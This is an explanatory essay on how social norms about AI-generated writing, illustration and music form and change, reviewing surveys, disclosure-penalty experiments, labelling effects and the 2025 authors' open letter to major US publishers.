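# Changing how creators, employers and audiences treat AI-generated writing, illustration and music

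## What a norm about AI use is and how to tell whether it has changed

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound from a short instruction, after being trained on very large collections of human-made work. Since 2022 it has competed with writers, illustrators and musicians for some of their work. People in and around those trades have argued over when a creator may use it, who must be told, and what the result is worth. Some of the argument is a matter for courts and legislatures, but much of it concerns social norms, which unions, professional bodies, prize organisers, platforms, software companies and campaigners have all tried to influence.

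The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public in 2022, followed in November by the chatbot ChatGPT. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023. In October 2024 thousands of artists and writers signed a statement against training AI on creative work without a licence. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, opened a certification scheme for human-written books in January 2025. The Nebula Awards for science fiction and fantasy changed their AI rule in December 2025, and the online music shop Bandcamp banned AI-generated music in January 2026.

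### Norms, attitudes and rules

A social norm is a shared expectation about what people in a group do and should do, backed by approval or disapproval. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people prefer to follow a norm only if they believe that enough others in the relevant group follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. How many is "enough" varies from person to person. In psychology, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) draws nearly the same distinction, between descriptive norms (what most people do) and injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of), and notes that the two sometimes conflict.

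An illustrator deciding whether to use an image generator for the background of a book cover has two kinds of expectation. Her descriptive expectation is her guess about how many other illustrators do this. Her injunctive expectation is her guess about what art directors and fellow illustrators would think of her if they knew. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals. One said that being "caught with AI art is a death sentence as an illustrator" because art directors blacklist at once. Another reported that publishing clients strongly enforce against AI, while advertising clients do so less. An illustrator who works for both can therefore face two different norms.

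Her own opinion of image generators is a private attitude, which can differ greatly from the norm. In one older survey that the encyclopedia cites, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. Most members of a trade could likewise privately accept AI-generated backgrounds while being convinced that the rest would be appalled.

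Philosophers disagree about whether that would count as a norm. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood hold that a significant share of the group must have the supporting attitude, and that a significant share must know this. By that standard, the relaxed illustrators share a mistaken belief but have no norm. Bicchieri holds that the beliefs about other people are enough. Her account seems to predict behavior better, since the illustrator decides whether to open the program based on her guess about the art director.

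A written rule differs from a norm in that somebody adopts it on a known date, can repeal it, and can enforce it against people who never agreed with it. Nobody can control a norm this directly, which is why some theorists regard norms as a difficult tool of regulation. Some regular behavior is not a norm either. An illustrator who avoids AI generators because she enjoys painting skies is following a personal preference, since she would keep painting them whatever her colleagues did.

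Two illustrators bidding for the same work show how a norm can hold and then collapse. Suppose each of them ranks the outcomes like this:

- best: she uses the generator and undercuts a rival who does not
- second: neither uses it
- third: both use it and fees fall
- worst: she holds out and the rival undercuts her

Each illustrator then does better by using the generator, whatever the rival does, so both end up with their third choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bicchieri argues that a norm changes the rankings. Once each illustrator cares about meeting the other's expectations, or fears the sanction, the best outcome is that both refrain. Both using the generator is second, undercutting a restrained rival is third, and holding out alone is still worst. The new game has two stable outcomes, everyone refraining and everyone using, and which one occurs depends on what each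 illustrator expects the other to do. If enough illustrators come to believe that their rivals have started using the generator, refraining is no longer the better choice, even if nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

The model rests on the assumption that using the generator is the selfish choice. Someone who wants AI accepted would reject the rankings, and might argue that clients benefit and fees don't fall. Self-interest is likely to influence that dispute. When two principles of fairness conflicted in an experiment by Xiao and Bicchieri, people tended to support the one that favoured them.

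When the two kinds of expectation conflict, the descriptive one has had more influence on behavior in laboratory experiments. Bicchieri and Xiao ran a game in which one player divides money with another, and told some players both what earlier players had done and what earlier players thought one ought to do. When the messages disagreed, only the information about what others had done affected the choice. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested a related question at Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were taking fossil wood. They placed marked pieces along the paths and varied the sign at the entrance. Visitors took 7.92% of the pieces when the sign said that many past visitors had removed wood, and 1.67% when it asked people not to remove any. Every path had a sign, so the experiment cannot show whether the first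 sign encouraged theft or merely failed to discourage it.

Neither setting had an art director with a blacklist, so the results may not fully carry over. Still, they give campaigners who want to keep AI images out some reason not to lead with the message that these images are everywhere. Companies that sell image generators have a strong reason to publicise the same fact.

*Norm perception as a vehicle for social change* lists three sources of people's expectations: the behaviour of individuals, summary information about a group, and signals from institutions. Prentice and Paluck (2020), in *Engineering social change using social norms*, add that people keep testing what they hear against what they see around them, so a poster seldom changes a norm by itself. They make an exception for household energy use. Reports comparing a home's consumption with its neighbours' do cut consumption, which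 they attribute to people being unable to see what their neighbours use. Private use of a chatbot or an image generator is about as hard to see, so published figures may be unusually influential here too.

Surveys of artists' AI use disagree widely. Jiang and colleagues found that 85% of the artists they surveyed never use generative AI in their work and 99% dislike it. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), which surveyed nearly 2,000 people in the US, UK and Japan, found that 34% of American illustrators and artists use AI every day. Jiang and colleagues recruited largely through the first author's networks and social media, and they acknowledge that advertising the survey as being about AI's effects on work may have attracted people with strong negative views. Adobe sells AI tools to the people it surveyed. An illustrator who read only one of these surveys would form a very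 different idea of her trade depending on which one it was.

### Four aims

People who want to change norms about AI in creative work have at least four different goals, and they often campaign together without noticing that their goals differ.

Some people want AI output excluded. Prominent among them are working illustrators, comics artists and the organisers of events where they sell. One digital artist told Jiang and colleagues that most conventions ban AI from the rows of tables where artists trade. Others want disclosure, meaning a statement by the creator, publisher or platform that AI played a part in a work. Academic publishers have gone furthest with disclosure, and many creators who use AI themselves are sympathetic to it. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) summarises literature on creative workers who like AI for brainstorming but demand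 transparency and reliable attribution.

A third group wants companies to get consent and pay for the work on which they train their models. Creators' trade bodies typically lead this effort. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* reports that a British coalition including the Society of Authors, the Independent Society of Musicians, the actors' union Equity and the Association of Photographers has protested against the taking of work without permission. Of the four aims, this one probably has the widest backing. The largest group in Adobe's survey mostly use AI weekly and report that it has helped them, yet 92% of them think companies should not train AI on artists' work without consent. Among the most sceptical group, the figure is 97%. But consent would not achieve exclusion, because a generator whose maker had paid for every training image could just as easily be used for the book cover instead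 of hiring the illustrator.

Finally, some want AI use to become ordinary and respectable. Software vendors want this, as do employers who want faster work. One respondent told Jiang and colleagues that a former boss had said staff "who want a future in this company" needed to embrace AI. Many creators want it too. In the survey behind *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), 66% of creative professionals reported earning more with AI and 80% expected it to enhance creativity. When the AI company Anthropic (2025) used its software to interview 125 creative professionals, 70% mentioned trying to manage their peers' judgement. They would benefit from a norm that made this unnecessary.

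Disclosure is the hardest of these to place because a label can help buyers avoid AI and also let honest users work openly. But if illustrators lose clients when they admit to using AI, a strong norm of exclusion will discourage the disclosure that many supporters of that norm also want.

### Grades of use

None of these aims is clear until its holder specifies how much AI, doing what. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that "AI" picks out no single class of things, so that critics slide between quite different targets and policy meant to govern "AI" as such must fail. That last step looks too strong, since a rule can always name the tool and the task. Their point does hold for the many rules and slogans that name neither. The range in creative work looks roughly like this:

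| Grade of use | Writing | Illustration | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Checking spelling and grammar | Removing dust from a scan | Cleaning noise off a vocal |
| Preparation | Research, ideas for titles | Reference images, rough layouts | Word lists for a lyric |
| Part of the work | Drafting a scene that the author rewrites | Generating a background behind drawn figures | Generating a backing part |
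| Whole work | A story from a prompt | A finished picture from a prompt | A finished song from a prompt |

The last row is AI-generated work, which a model produced entirely or mostly. AI-assisted work is made by a person with AI help on some parts or steps. Schemes draw the line between the two in different places, and some leave out correction.

Few people object to a spell-checker, and a song generated from a one-line prompt is easy to classify, whether or not people like it. Most disagreements are about the uses in between, partly because those uses are so common. Among the creative professionals in Adobe's survey who do each task, 86% use AI to find references and inspiration, 83% to brainstorm and 67% to revise after feedback. These uses are seldom visible in the finished work.

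Creators themselves can lose track of the boundary. All 125 creative professionals Anthropic interviewed wanted to stay in control of their work, but many acknowledged moments when the AI drove the decisions, and one artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Artists who refuse to use AI can still end up in the middle rows. A 3D artist who avoids image generators told Jiang and colleagues about clients who supply AI-generated pictures as the starting point for a job.

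### Attitude, rule and behaviour

To judge whether a campaign changed anything, it helps to check separately whether people's attitudes changed, whether an organisation adopted a rule, and whether anyone behaved differently. A change in one is only weak evidence of a change in the others.

Rules can change what people think the norm is without changing their own opinions. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017) examines the June 2015 US ruling in favour of same-sex marriage, using five rounds of surveys with 1,063 people. Perceived social support for such marriages rose, but people's own opinions did not change. In a separate controlled experiment, presenting a favourable ruling as likely changed both perceived support and personal opinions. It is not known whether a prize committee or a trade association has any comparable authority.

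Rules can also have little effect on behaviour. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 academic journals, about 70% of which had a policy on AI writing. They estimated the share of AI text in 5.2 million papers and found that it grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy. Only 27 of the journals banned AI, while 3,556 allowed it if authors declared it, so the behaviour to check is whether authors declare their AI use. He and Bu could search the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and 76 of them contained a declaration. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, but by then they estimated that about forty papers showed signs of AI use for every one that declared it.

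Some of that gap may have an innocent explanation. He and Bu could not tell language polishing from drafting. They searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections, but a few journals collect declarations in cover letters. They also had no data on when journals adopted their policies, so they treated a month-old policy the same as a two-year-old one.

Behaviour can change before attitudes do. In *Where Does the Human End?*, a 2026 study of Chinese digital painters over five years, one painter recalled, "I didn't trust it, but everyone around me was testing it." Another remembered that people had laughed at AI drawings only the year before. By 2023 and 2024, several of the painters were using AI in work for clients while still worrying about copyright. A count of users would have shown a change of norm that an opinion poll might have missed.

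Asking people what they do can also give misleading results. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* describes a survey by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas in which about 60% of students reported using AI but put the figure for their peers at about 90%. The researchers attribute the gap to students under-reporting their own use out of embarrassment. Students could also be overestimating their peers' use. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at one college, found that they do, most of all in groups that use AI least. Both explanations could be true. Neither survey covered working creators, but those who could lose a client if their AI use were exposed surely have at least as strong a motive to under-report it as students do.

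The measure of changed behaviour depends on the aim. For exclusion, it is whether people buy or publish fewer AI works. For disclosure, it is the share of AI users who declare their use. For consent, it is signed licences and actual payments. For acceptance, it is whether creators use AI openly and keep their clients.

### Did the campaign cause it?

Suppose a publisher stops buying AI-generated covers a year after illustrators began a campaign. The cause may have been the campaign, the law, the cost of the tools, the quality of the models, or a burst of bad publicity that the campaigners didn't arrange.

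These explanations lead to different predictions. Clients told some of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey to avoid AI because of copyright, data protection and confidentiality agreements. Those clients should accept AI use once a court ruling or a contract removes the risk. If cost is the cause, AI use should change with prices and deadlines, including in places the campaign never reached. If model quality is the cause, the change should coincide with new model releases. If publicity is the cause, there should be a sudden retreat from AI that fades as coverage declines, unless a new expectation has formed in the meantime.

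Model quality needs particular attention because artists who avoid AI for its poor results can appear to object to it on principle. One designer gave up on AI tools because they "consistently failed to produce useable results". An illustrator tried Midjourney and stopped after learning that its developers had used artists' work without permission. A survey records both as artists who do not use AI, but a better model would remove only the designer's reason.

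The most convincing evidence would compare similar groups, only some of which the campaign had reached, with known dates and a measure of behaviour that doesn't rely on self-reports. It would also show expectations changing before behaviour did, since norms are supposed to influence behaviour through expectations. Prentice and Paluck describe a project against conflict in high schools that came fairly close to this standard. The researchers mapped each school's social network, recruited the students who attracted the most attention, and had them speak publicly against conflict. Other students' ideas of what was normal changed, and conflict fell, as measured by the schools' administrative records. In publishing and music, the equivalent records would be submission logs, contracts, credits and royalty statements, most of which belong to companies with no obligation to share them.

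## How audiences respond when told that AI was used

Labels, certificates for human-made work and boycotts are all based on the assumption that audiences care who made a work. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, because companies seldom publish sales records. Participants usually rate a story, song or picture slightly lower when they believe AI made it. It is much less certain that they also pay less for it.

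### The same story under two labels

The basic experiment gives everyone the same work but varies what they are told about who made it. One reader sees a poem attributed to ChatGPT, while another sees the same poem attributed to a poet. Researchers assign the labels at random, so if the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label must be the cause. A fall in ratings, trust or payment caused by disclosing AI use is called the disclosure penalty.

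Raj, Berg and Seamans ran the largest series of experiments of this kind for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. Between March 2023 and June 2024, they recruited American readers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Readers rated poems or short prose for quality, creativity and enjoyment, or for general appeal. Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, reports that an AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%.

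In much of the series, the researchers tried to make the penalty grow or shrink. They asked some readers to judge objective quality and coherence instead of artistry, and had others first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. They also gave the AI a name, a gender and a portrait, which seemed to increase the penalty in one experiment but not in two repeats. Nothing they tried changed the penalty reliably, and readers familiar with AI tools penalised AI about as much as other readers did.

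The last two experiments by Raj and colleagues matter most to people who use AI for only part of a work, because they attributed a story to an AI model, a person, or a person using an AI model. In the final experiment, 1,572 readers judged prize-winning short stories from 2018 to 2022, which were presumably written without AI. The AI label lowered the appeal score by 0.393 points, and the "person using AI" label lowered it by 0.390. A novelist who discloses that AI helped with one scene may therefore lose as much goodwill as someone who generated the whole book. But readers were not told how much the AI had helped, and a narrower statement, such as "AI checked the spelling", might do less damage.

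A smaller experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), seems to contradict all this. In it, 254 Americans each read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by the AI model Claude. Some saw a human author's name, some saw Claude's, and some saw no author line. On an index from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. None of the differences was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them.

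The two results are closer than they look. A fall from 4.72 to 4.52 is about 4%, not far from the 6.2% average in the larger series. Todasco and Cesare had roughly 80 readers per label, so they would probably have missed a real penalty of that size, and they acknowledge that their experiment could detect only medium effects. The low score for the unlabelled story is harder to reconcile with a penalty, and they note that it is also consistent with no penalty.

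That third group matters because a publisher with an AI-assisted book can label it or leave it unlabelled, but can't honestly credit it to a person working alone. Most experiments compare an AI label with a human one, so they may overstate what a publisher loses by disclosing AI use. They may also be better at measuring the combined effect of AI labels and human-made marks than the effect of either alone.

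Raj stresses in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the experiments do not measure the quality of AI writing, because the text never varied. They also cannot predict whether readers would prefer a real AI novel to a human one. Participants were shown the label and paid to read on, whereas a shopper can overlook it or leave. Even among these paid readers, 43 of the 300 people whom Todasco and Cesare recruited could not correctly recall the author line afterwards.

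### Why the label lowers ratings

Todasco and Cesare asked readers to estimate how long the story had taken to write. The typical estimate was 148 minutes when the author line credited a human, 6 minutes when it credited an AI, and 75 minutes when there was no author line. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, including those who believed that an AI had written it.

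Raj and colleagues put more weight on authenticity. Whenever they measured how authentic a story seemed, the AI label lowered that score, and the penalty disappeared once they adjusted for authenticity statistically. The same was largely true of perceived effort in the three experiments that measured it. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not how authentic a story seemed to each reader. A reader who dislikes a story for any reason may well call it inauthentic.

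If the penalty comes from a perceived lack of effort, a creator could reduce it by showing drafts, sketches or a log of hours. A log of hours would help much less if the penalty comes from the lack of a human experience behind the work. None of these experiments varied effort directly while keeping the label the same. Todasco and Cesare recommend that test next.

### Music and trust

Many people imagine a story while listening to instrumental music, which gives researchers a subtler measure of their response than a rating. *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026) tested whether an AI label interferes with this. In the first study, 99 Americans heard six one-minute classical pieces, all composed by humans, and guessed whether a person or a computer had composed each one. Listeners were more likely to imagine a story when they thought a person had composed the piece, but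 imagining a story could have led them to guess that.

In the second study, listeners engaged less with music when they were told that AI had composed it. Wu and Holmes played eight clips to 300 people, four by human composers and four by AI software, with "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" on the screen. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces with the human label and 50% of those with the AI label. Their average rating of how engaging the story was fell from 3.42 to 3.23 on a six-point scale. The label's effects were modest, and whether a human or AI had actually composed the piece made no clear difference. Two earlier versions with longer descriptions of the composer gave mostly non-significant results, though both were too small to be conclusive.

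In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) divided 178 listeners into three groups and used 76 tracks from the music generators Suno and Stable Audio. Listeners who were told that AI had composed the music gave it an average liking score of 2.88 on a five-point scale. The average was 3.18 among those told that the tracks came from film soundtracks, and 2.87 among those told that some tracks were by people and some by AI, and asked to guess which were which.

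When the researchers adjusted for listeners' personalities and attitudes to AI, the gap between the AI and soundtrack groups shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that attitudes mattered more than the label, which seems too strong. Listeners were randomly assigned to groups, so attitudes should have been similar across them, and they answered the questionnaire about AI after hearing the music, when the label could already have influenced their answers. The adjusted estimate still suggests a penalty for the AI label, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.43 points. The word "soundtrack" may also have made the music seem more glamorous.

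*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) summarises several earlier experiments in which labelling paintings as AI-made caused people to like them less and find them less beautiful, profound and valuable than identical paintings without that label. The effect of disclosure is therefore negative in writing, illustration and music.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested whether disclosing AI use lowers trust in the user, across tasks that ranged from writing messages to making art. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that trust consistently fell across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference, which weakens the case that a universal disclosure rule would remove the stigma. The loss of trust was smaller among people who like technology, but it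 did not disappear.

In these experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when a third party revealed the AI use, and less when users disclosed it themselves. An illustrator who says nothing therefore risks a greater loss of trust if someone else reveals it.

### Does anyone pay less?

Many people say they would avoid AI work. In a survey for the streaming service Deezer, reported in Chorus.fm's *Survey Says Users Want AI-Music Disclosure*, 40% of respondents said they would skip AI-generated songs entirely. Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, though, and results are more mixed in experiments where people must give something up to avoid AI work.

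Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, recruited 654 Americans and showed them a biography of the author Jason Brown, followed by a short story GPT-4 had written in his style. Half of the readers were told that ChatGPT wrote the story, and the others believed Brown had. The story broke off in the middle, and readers stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing work they would do for it. A random draw then set the amount of money or work required, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave the required amount and got the ending. Readers therefore had no reason to misstate their offers, because a false offer could only lead them to get an ending they didn't want on those terms or miss one they did.

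Readers rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower when it carried an AI label. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. The average offers of money and work differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Readers also spent about 2% less time on the AI-labelled story, a difference that could be due to chance.

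Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, most commonly because it is more meaningful and because they care about writers' livelihoods. This group rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it carried the AI label, but they offered practically the same amount of money and work for its ending with or without the label.

Some of this gap between opinion and payment may exist only because the experiment was too imprecise to detect a small fall in payment. Abel and Johnson found that readers whose ratings were one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more. At that rate, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should reduce the average offer of about 18 cents by only 1.3 cents, or 7%. The experiment could easily have missed a loss that small, since its data rule out only falls in payment larger than 0.18 standard deviations, which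 is probably 2 to 3 cents. The results therefore give good reason to doubt a large boycott by ordinary readers, but they don't show that the label has no effect on payment.

As a cruder test involving money, Raj and colleagues asked 864 readers in one experiment whether they would give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample. The AI label made no detectable difference, but its effect on ratings was also weak in that experiment, so the result adds only a little support.

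The evidence on music points the other way. *When Music is Made by AI*, by Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, reports three studies with German-speaking participants. The first surveyed 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021, before most of them had used generative AI, and a majority did not object to AI music. In the second, in 2024, 425 people rated electronic dance music, and telling them that AI had made it did not lower their ratings. In the third, 1,248 people heard pop or electronic songs, some human-made and some AI-generated, with or without being told which.

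Listeners in the third study liked the AI songs better on average. But when they learned that AI had made a song, they were less keen to hear it again and willing to pay less for it. Friedrichsen and colleagues attribute this mainly to pop listeners. The researchers suggest that labelling AI songs might protect musicians' share of streaming income, if listeners can easily find music they know is human-made.

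Auctions bring the choice closer to a real purchase. In *Valuing AI Art*, Heinrich (2026) registered a plan for 1,068 people to bid on either artworks or mugs printed with haiku. Under the plan, each bidder has £12 and learns whether a person or an AI made the items. Four bidders compete in each of ten sealed auctions, and one auction, picked at random, counts. The highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. *A Silver Lining?* (Lane, Pickard and colleagues, 2026), a working paper co-written by Heinrich, also compares preferences for human and AI production in two domains.

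These auctions have two advantages over the interrupted story. Bidders compete for something they can keep and display, and they have more money to lose. However, the AI and human lots are different objects, so the researchers have to select them carefully to make them comparable. A gap in bids would reflect both the label and any remaining differences between the items.

### Why the results differ

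The type of work is one likely reason these results differ. Friedrichsen and colleagues found no penalty when they tested only electronic music. Stammer and colleagues describe earlier research in which an AI label hurt classical music but not electronic music, which people already expect to sound artificial. Pop fans may also be paying for a connection with a singer, which readers of a short story by a stranger don't have. Stammer and colleagues found no difference between genres in their own data, but their sample was small for that comparison.

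The effect of small stakes is harder to judge. A 50-cent decision may still reveal readers' principles, because anyone who wanted to punish AI writing could have done so for almost nothing. Abel and Johnson point out that their readers decided in private, whereas people may pay extra for human work partly so that others will see them do it. This would apply more to a print on the wall or a concert ticket than to an e-book.

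Timing could matter more than either. Abel and Johnson's readers knew about the AI from the start, but they were midway through the story and wanted to know how it ended when they said what they would pay. A shopper sees the label before starting to read. *Liking Without Endorsing*, a paper in *Psychology and Marketing*, reports three experiments on AI music and concludes that the maker's identity has less influence on judgements of quality once people have heard a song. If that is right, a label on a product page or in a search result should do more harm than the same words at the end of the book or in the song's credits.

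People may also react more strongly when they have a human-made alternative. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026), 152 people compared an AI track with a human one, for both calm and upbeat music. Of those who saw truthful labels, 41% preferred the AI track in the calm pair and 37% in the upbeat pair. When the labels were swapped, so that the AI track appeared to be the human one, the figures were 72% and 50%.

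A mild dislike of AI lowers a work's score by only a fraction of a point when people rate it on its own on a seven-point scale, but it can decide which of two similar tracks they choose. The experiment had only one pair of tracks for each mood, and one of its authors works for the company that composed the human tracks, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, a music supervisor choosing between near-identical background tracks faces much the same choice as these listeners.

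### What people assume when there is no label

Most works carry no statement about AI, so people judge for themselves whether it was used. They tend to credit a person with the works they like. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which a blog asked its readers to sort 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, into human and AI work. Of more than 11,000 participants, 9,152 named a favourite picture that they had also judged. They were 22.1 percentage points more likely to credit a human artist with their favourite than with other pictures, after adjusting for how human each picture looked to participants overall and how often each person answered "human".

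People who liked a picture more were more likely to guess that a person had made it. This held for all 50 pictures, and about equally for the human-made and the AI-generated ones. It also held among the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art. For 47% of them, their favourite picture was AI-generated, and 80% of those respondents believed that a person had made it. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them, and higher ratings again went with a guess of "human".

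It is unclear whether people enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or think a person made it because they enjoy it. The poem ratings suggest that the link doesn't depend on answering the authorship question first, but readers could still have guessed without being asked, and their guesses could have affected their ratings. Either way, people who sincerely say they have never liked AI art may have liked a good deal of it without knowing it was AI-generated.

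An experiment on news has the same ambiguity. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults an article with either an agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a credit or AI label. Whichever version people saw, about 37% to 39% asked for the outlet's newsletter. But demand was roughly 10 percentage points lower among those who thought the picture was AI-generated, even when it was a real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour. However, they asked about the picture only after the newsletter decision, so existing distrust of the outlet may have made people both less likely to want the newsletter and more likely to suspect the picture.

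Labelling some works as AI-generated can also make unlabelled works more credible, an effect called implied authenticity. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Everyone saw twelve posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. Belief that the pictured event had happened fell by about 0.27 standard deviations for labelled images and rose by about a fifth of that amount for unlabelled ones.

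Three AI images in each labelled group had no label, just like the real photographs. A gain of roughly 0.05 standard deviations is tiny, and believing that a protest took place is different from believing that a person painted a picture. If a similar effect occurs in art, though, partial labelling would slightly reward people who evade it. The larger the share of AI works that go undeclared, the more of the benefit would go to those works instead of to human artists.

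But talk of AI could also make people suspicious of everything. Stammer and colleagues' third group was told that the tracks were a mixture of human and AI-generated music, and had to guess which were which. They liked the music no better than the group who believed that all of it was AI-generated. The guessing task may have spoiled their enjoyment, but the result suggests that vague publicity about AI may not help unlabelled human musicians.

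### Predicting the effect of one label

A novelist who used AI to draft some scenes expects to sell 1,000 copies of her e-book at $5 each. She is considering adding "written with AI assistance" to the shop page. She isn't famous, nobody is organising a boycott, and the shop does not hide or demote labelled books.

Readers' opinions are easier to predict. If the book would have averaged 5.0 on a seven-point scale, the 6.2% penalty lowers that to about 4.7. A reasonable range is 4.6 to 5.0, where the low end uses the penalty for the prize-winning stories and the high end assumes no penalty. The word "assistance" probably won't help her.

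The sales estimates in the table involve more guesswork. They assume that half of potential buyers notice the line, and that the number of buyers falls by the same percentage as the amount people will pay.

| Assumption about buyers who notice | Fall in purchases among them | Copies lost out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| They rate the book lower but buy it anyway | 0% | 0 |
| They pay less in proportion to their lower ratings | 7% | 35 |
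| They react as strongly as Abel and Johnson's data allow | about 15% | 75 |
| Everyone who claims to value human writing more refuses to buy | 37% | 185 |

A sensible forecast is a loss of 0 to 75 copies, or up to $375. The last row is a stress test, because the people who made that claim did not act on it when they had the chance. If every buyer notices the line, all the losses double. They could also be larger if many buyers were already unsure about the price, or if the shop displays a similar human-written novel beside hers. Given what Friedrichsen and colleagues found, the forecast should be closer to the higher rows for a pop song and closer to zero for electronic dance music.

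She could instead say nothing and risk exposure. If she would lose 75 sales by disclosing and 300 by being exposed, silence loses fewer sales on average only while the chance of exposure is below 75/300, or 25%. The 300 figure is invented, because Schilke and Reimann measured trust, not sales. But the calculation shows why a disclosure penalty of even a few percent discourages honest labelling when detection is unlikely.

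## Running open letters, petitions and boycotts

A reader who slightly prefers human writing has almost no influence on a publisher, because the publisher never learns why one copy went unsold. Open letters, petitions and boycotts combine many such preferences and present them to someone who can act on them.

### How a campaign applies pressure

Organisers first need a target that can grant what they want. A publisher can stop buying AI-generated covers, but it can't stop an AI company from training on books. The demand should also be one the target can answer yes or no. "Respect human creativity" doesn't work because every publisher already claims to do that. "Hire only human narrators for your audiobooks" is better because anyone can later check the credits.

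Organisers then show the target how much support they have, usually with a list of names, and threaten consequences if it refuses. Unions of journalists and musicians can threaten to strike, authors can withhold their next book, and customers can stop buying. Some independent booksellers have publicly pledged to stock no AI-generated or AI-assisted books, according to Foster in *Publishing's Thoughts on AI*, though they have no reliable way to identify such books.

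Protesters have to convince a publisher that refusing their demands will cost it money. Suppose AI tools would save a publisher $2 million a year, and each of 70 protesting authors brings it $1 million in annual profit (both figures are invented). Refusing still makes financial sense if the publisher expects one author to leave, but not if it expects three to. A list of 70 names does little to show how many would leave. Publishers seem to make this kind of calculation. The journalist Jane Friedman says in Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026) that publishers and agents are privately trying to work out how much AI assistance would lose them more money than it makes.

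Ordinary readers probably exert little pressure, since Abel and Johnson found little sign that they pay less for AI writing. A threat from authors should carry more weight, because a bestselling novelist is much harder to replace than a single reader.

### The authors' letter to the big publishers

In June 2025 more than 70 authors, including Colleen Hoover, Emily Henry, R.F. Kuang and Dennis Lehane, signed Lit Hub's *Against AI*, an open letter to American publishers. It named the five largest: Penguin Random House, HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster, Hachette and Macmillan. Veltman (2025) reported in *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* that more than 1,100 people added their names within a day.

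Authors had previously protested mostly by suing AI companies. That week, two federal judges had ruled in favour of Anthropic and Meta in copyright cases. Rioghnach Robinson, one of the letter's organisers, told Veltman that publishers might now be the last line of defence.

The letter asked publishers to make seven pledges. They would not publish books written with AI tools that "stole from our authors", invent authors for such books, or use such tools in design. They would not replace staff with AI, even partially, create jobs supervising its output, or turn existing jobs into such roles. They would use only human narrators for audiobooks.

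Several of these are easy to answer yes or no, but most apply only to AI built on stolen work. A publisher could arguably generate a novel with a properly licensed model without breaking its promise. The promise not to replace staff has no such condition, although outsiders would struggle to check whether software had "partially" replaced an editor. The threat was also vague, since the authors wrote only that their future contracts would reflect these beliefs "to every extent possible".

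Simon & Schuster was the only one of the five publishers to answer Veltman before publication. It said it "takes these concerns seriously" and was protecting authors' intellectual property, but it did not address any of the seven pledges. Foster mentions no reply from the other four and found that none of the five had a public, company-wide rule against authors using AI.

Hachette Book Group already had a policy close to some of the demands three months before the letter. Its *Author AI FAQ* (2025) separates "operational" uses of AI from "creative" ones that replace a writer, designer, illustrator or translator. The company promises to avoid creative uses, or at least to get the rights holders' consent. But it counts short marketing copy as operational and makes no promise about jobs. The copy online in June 2026 still had the March 2025 date, so the letter does not seem to have changed the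 policy.

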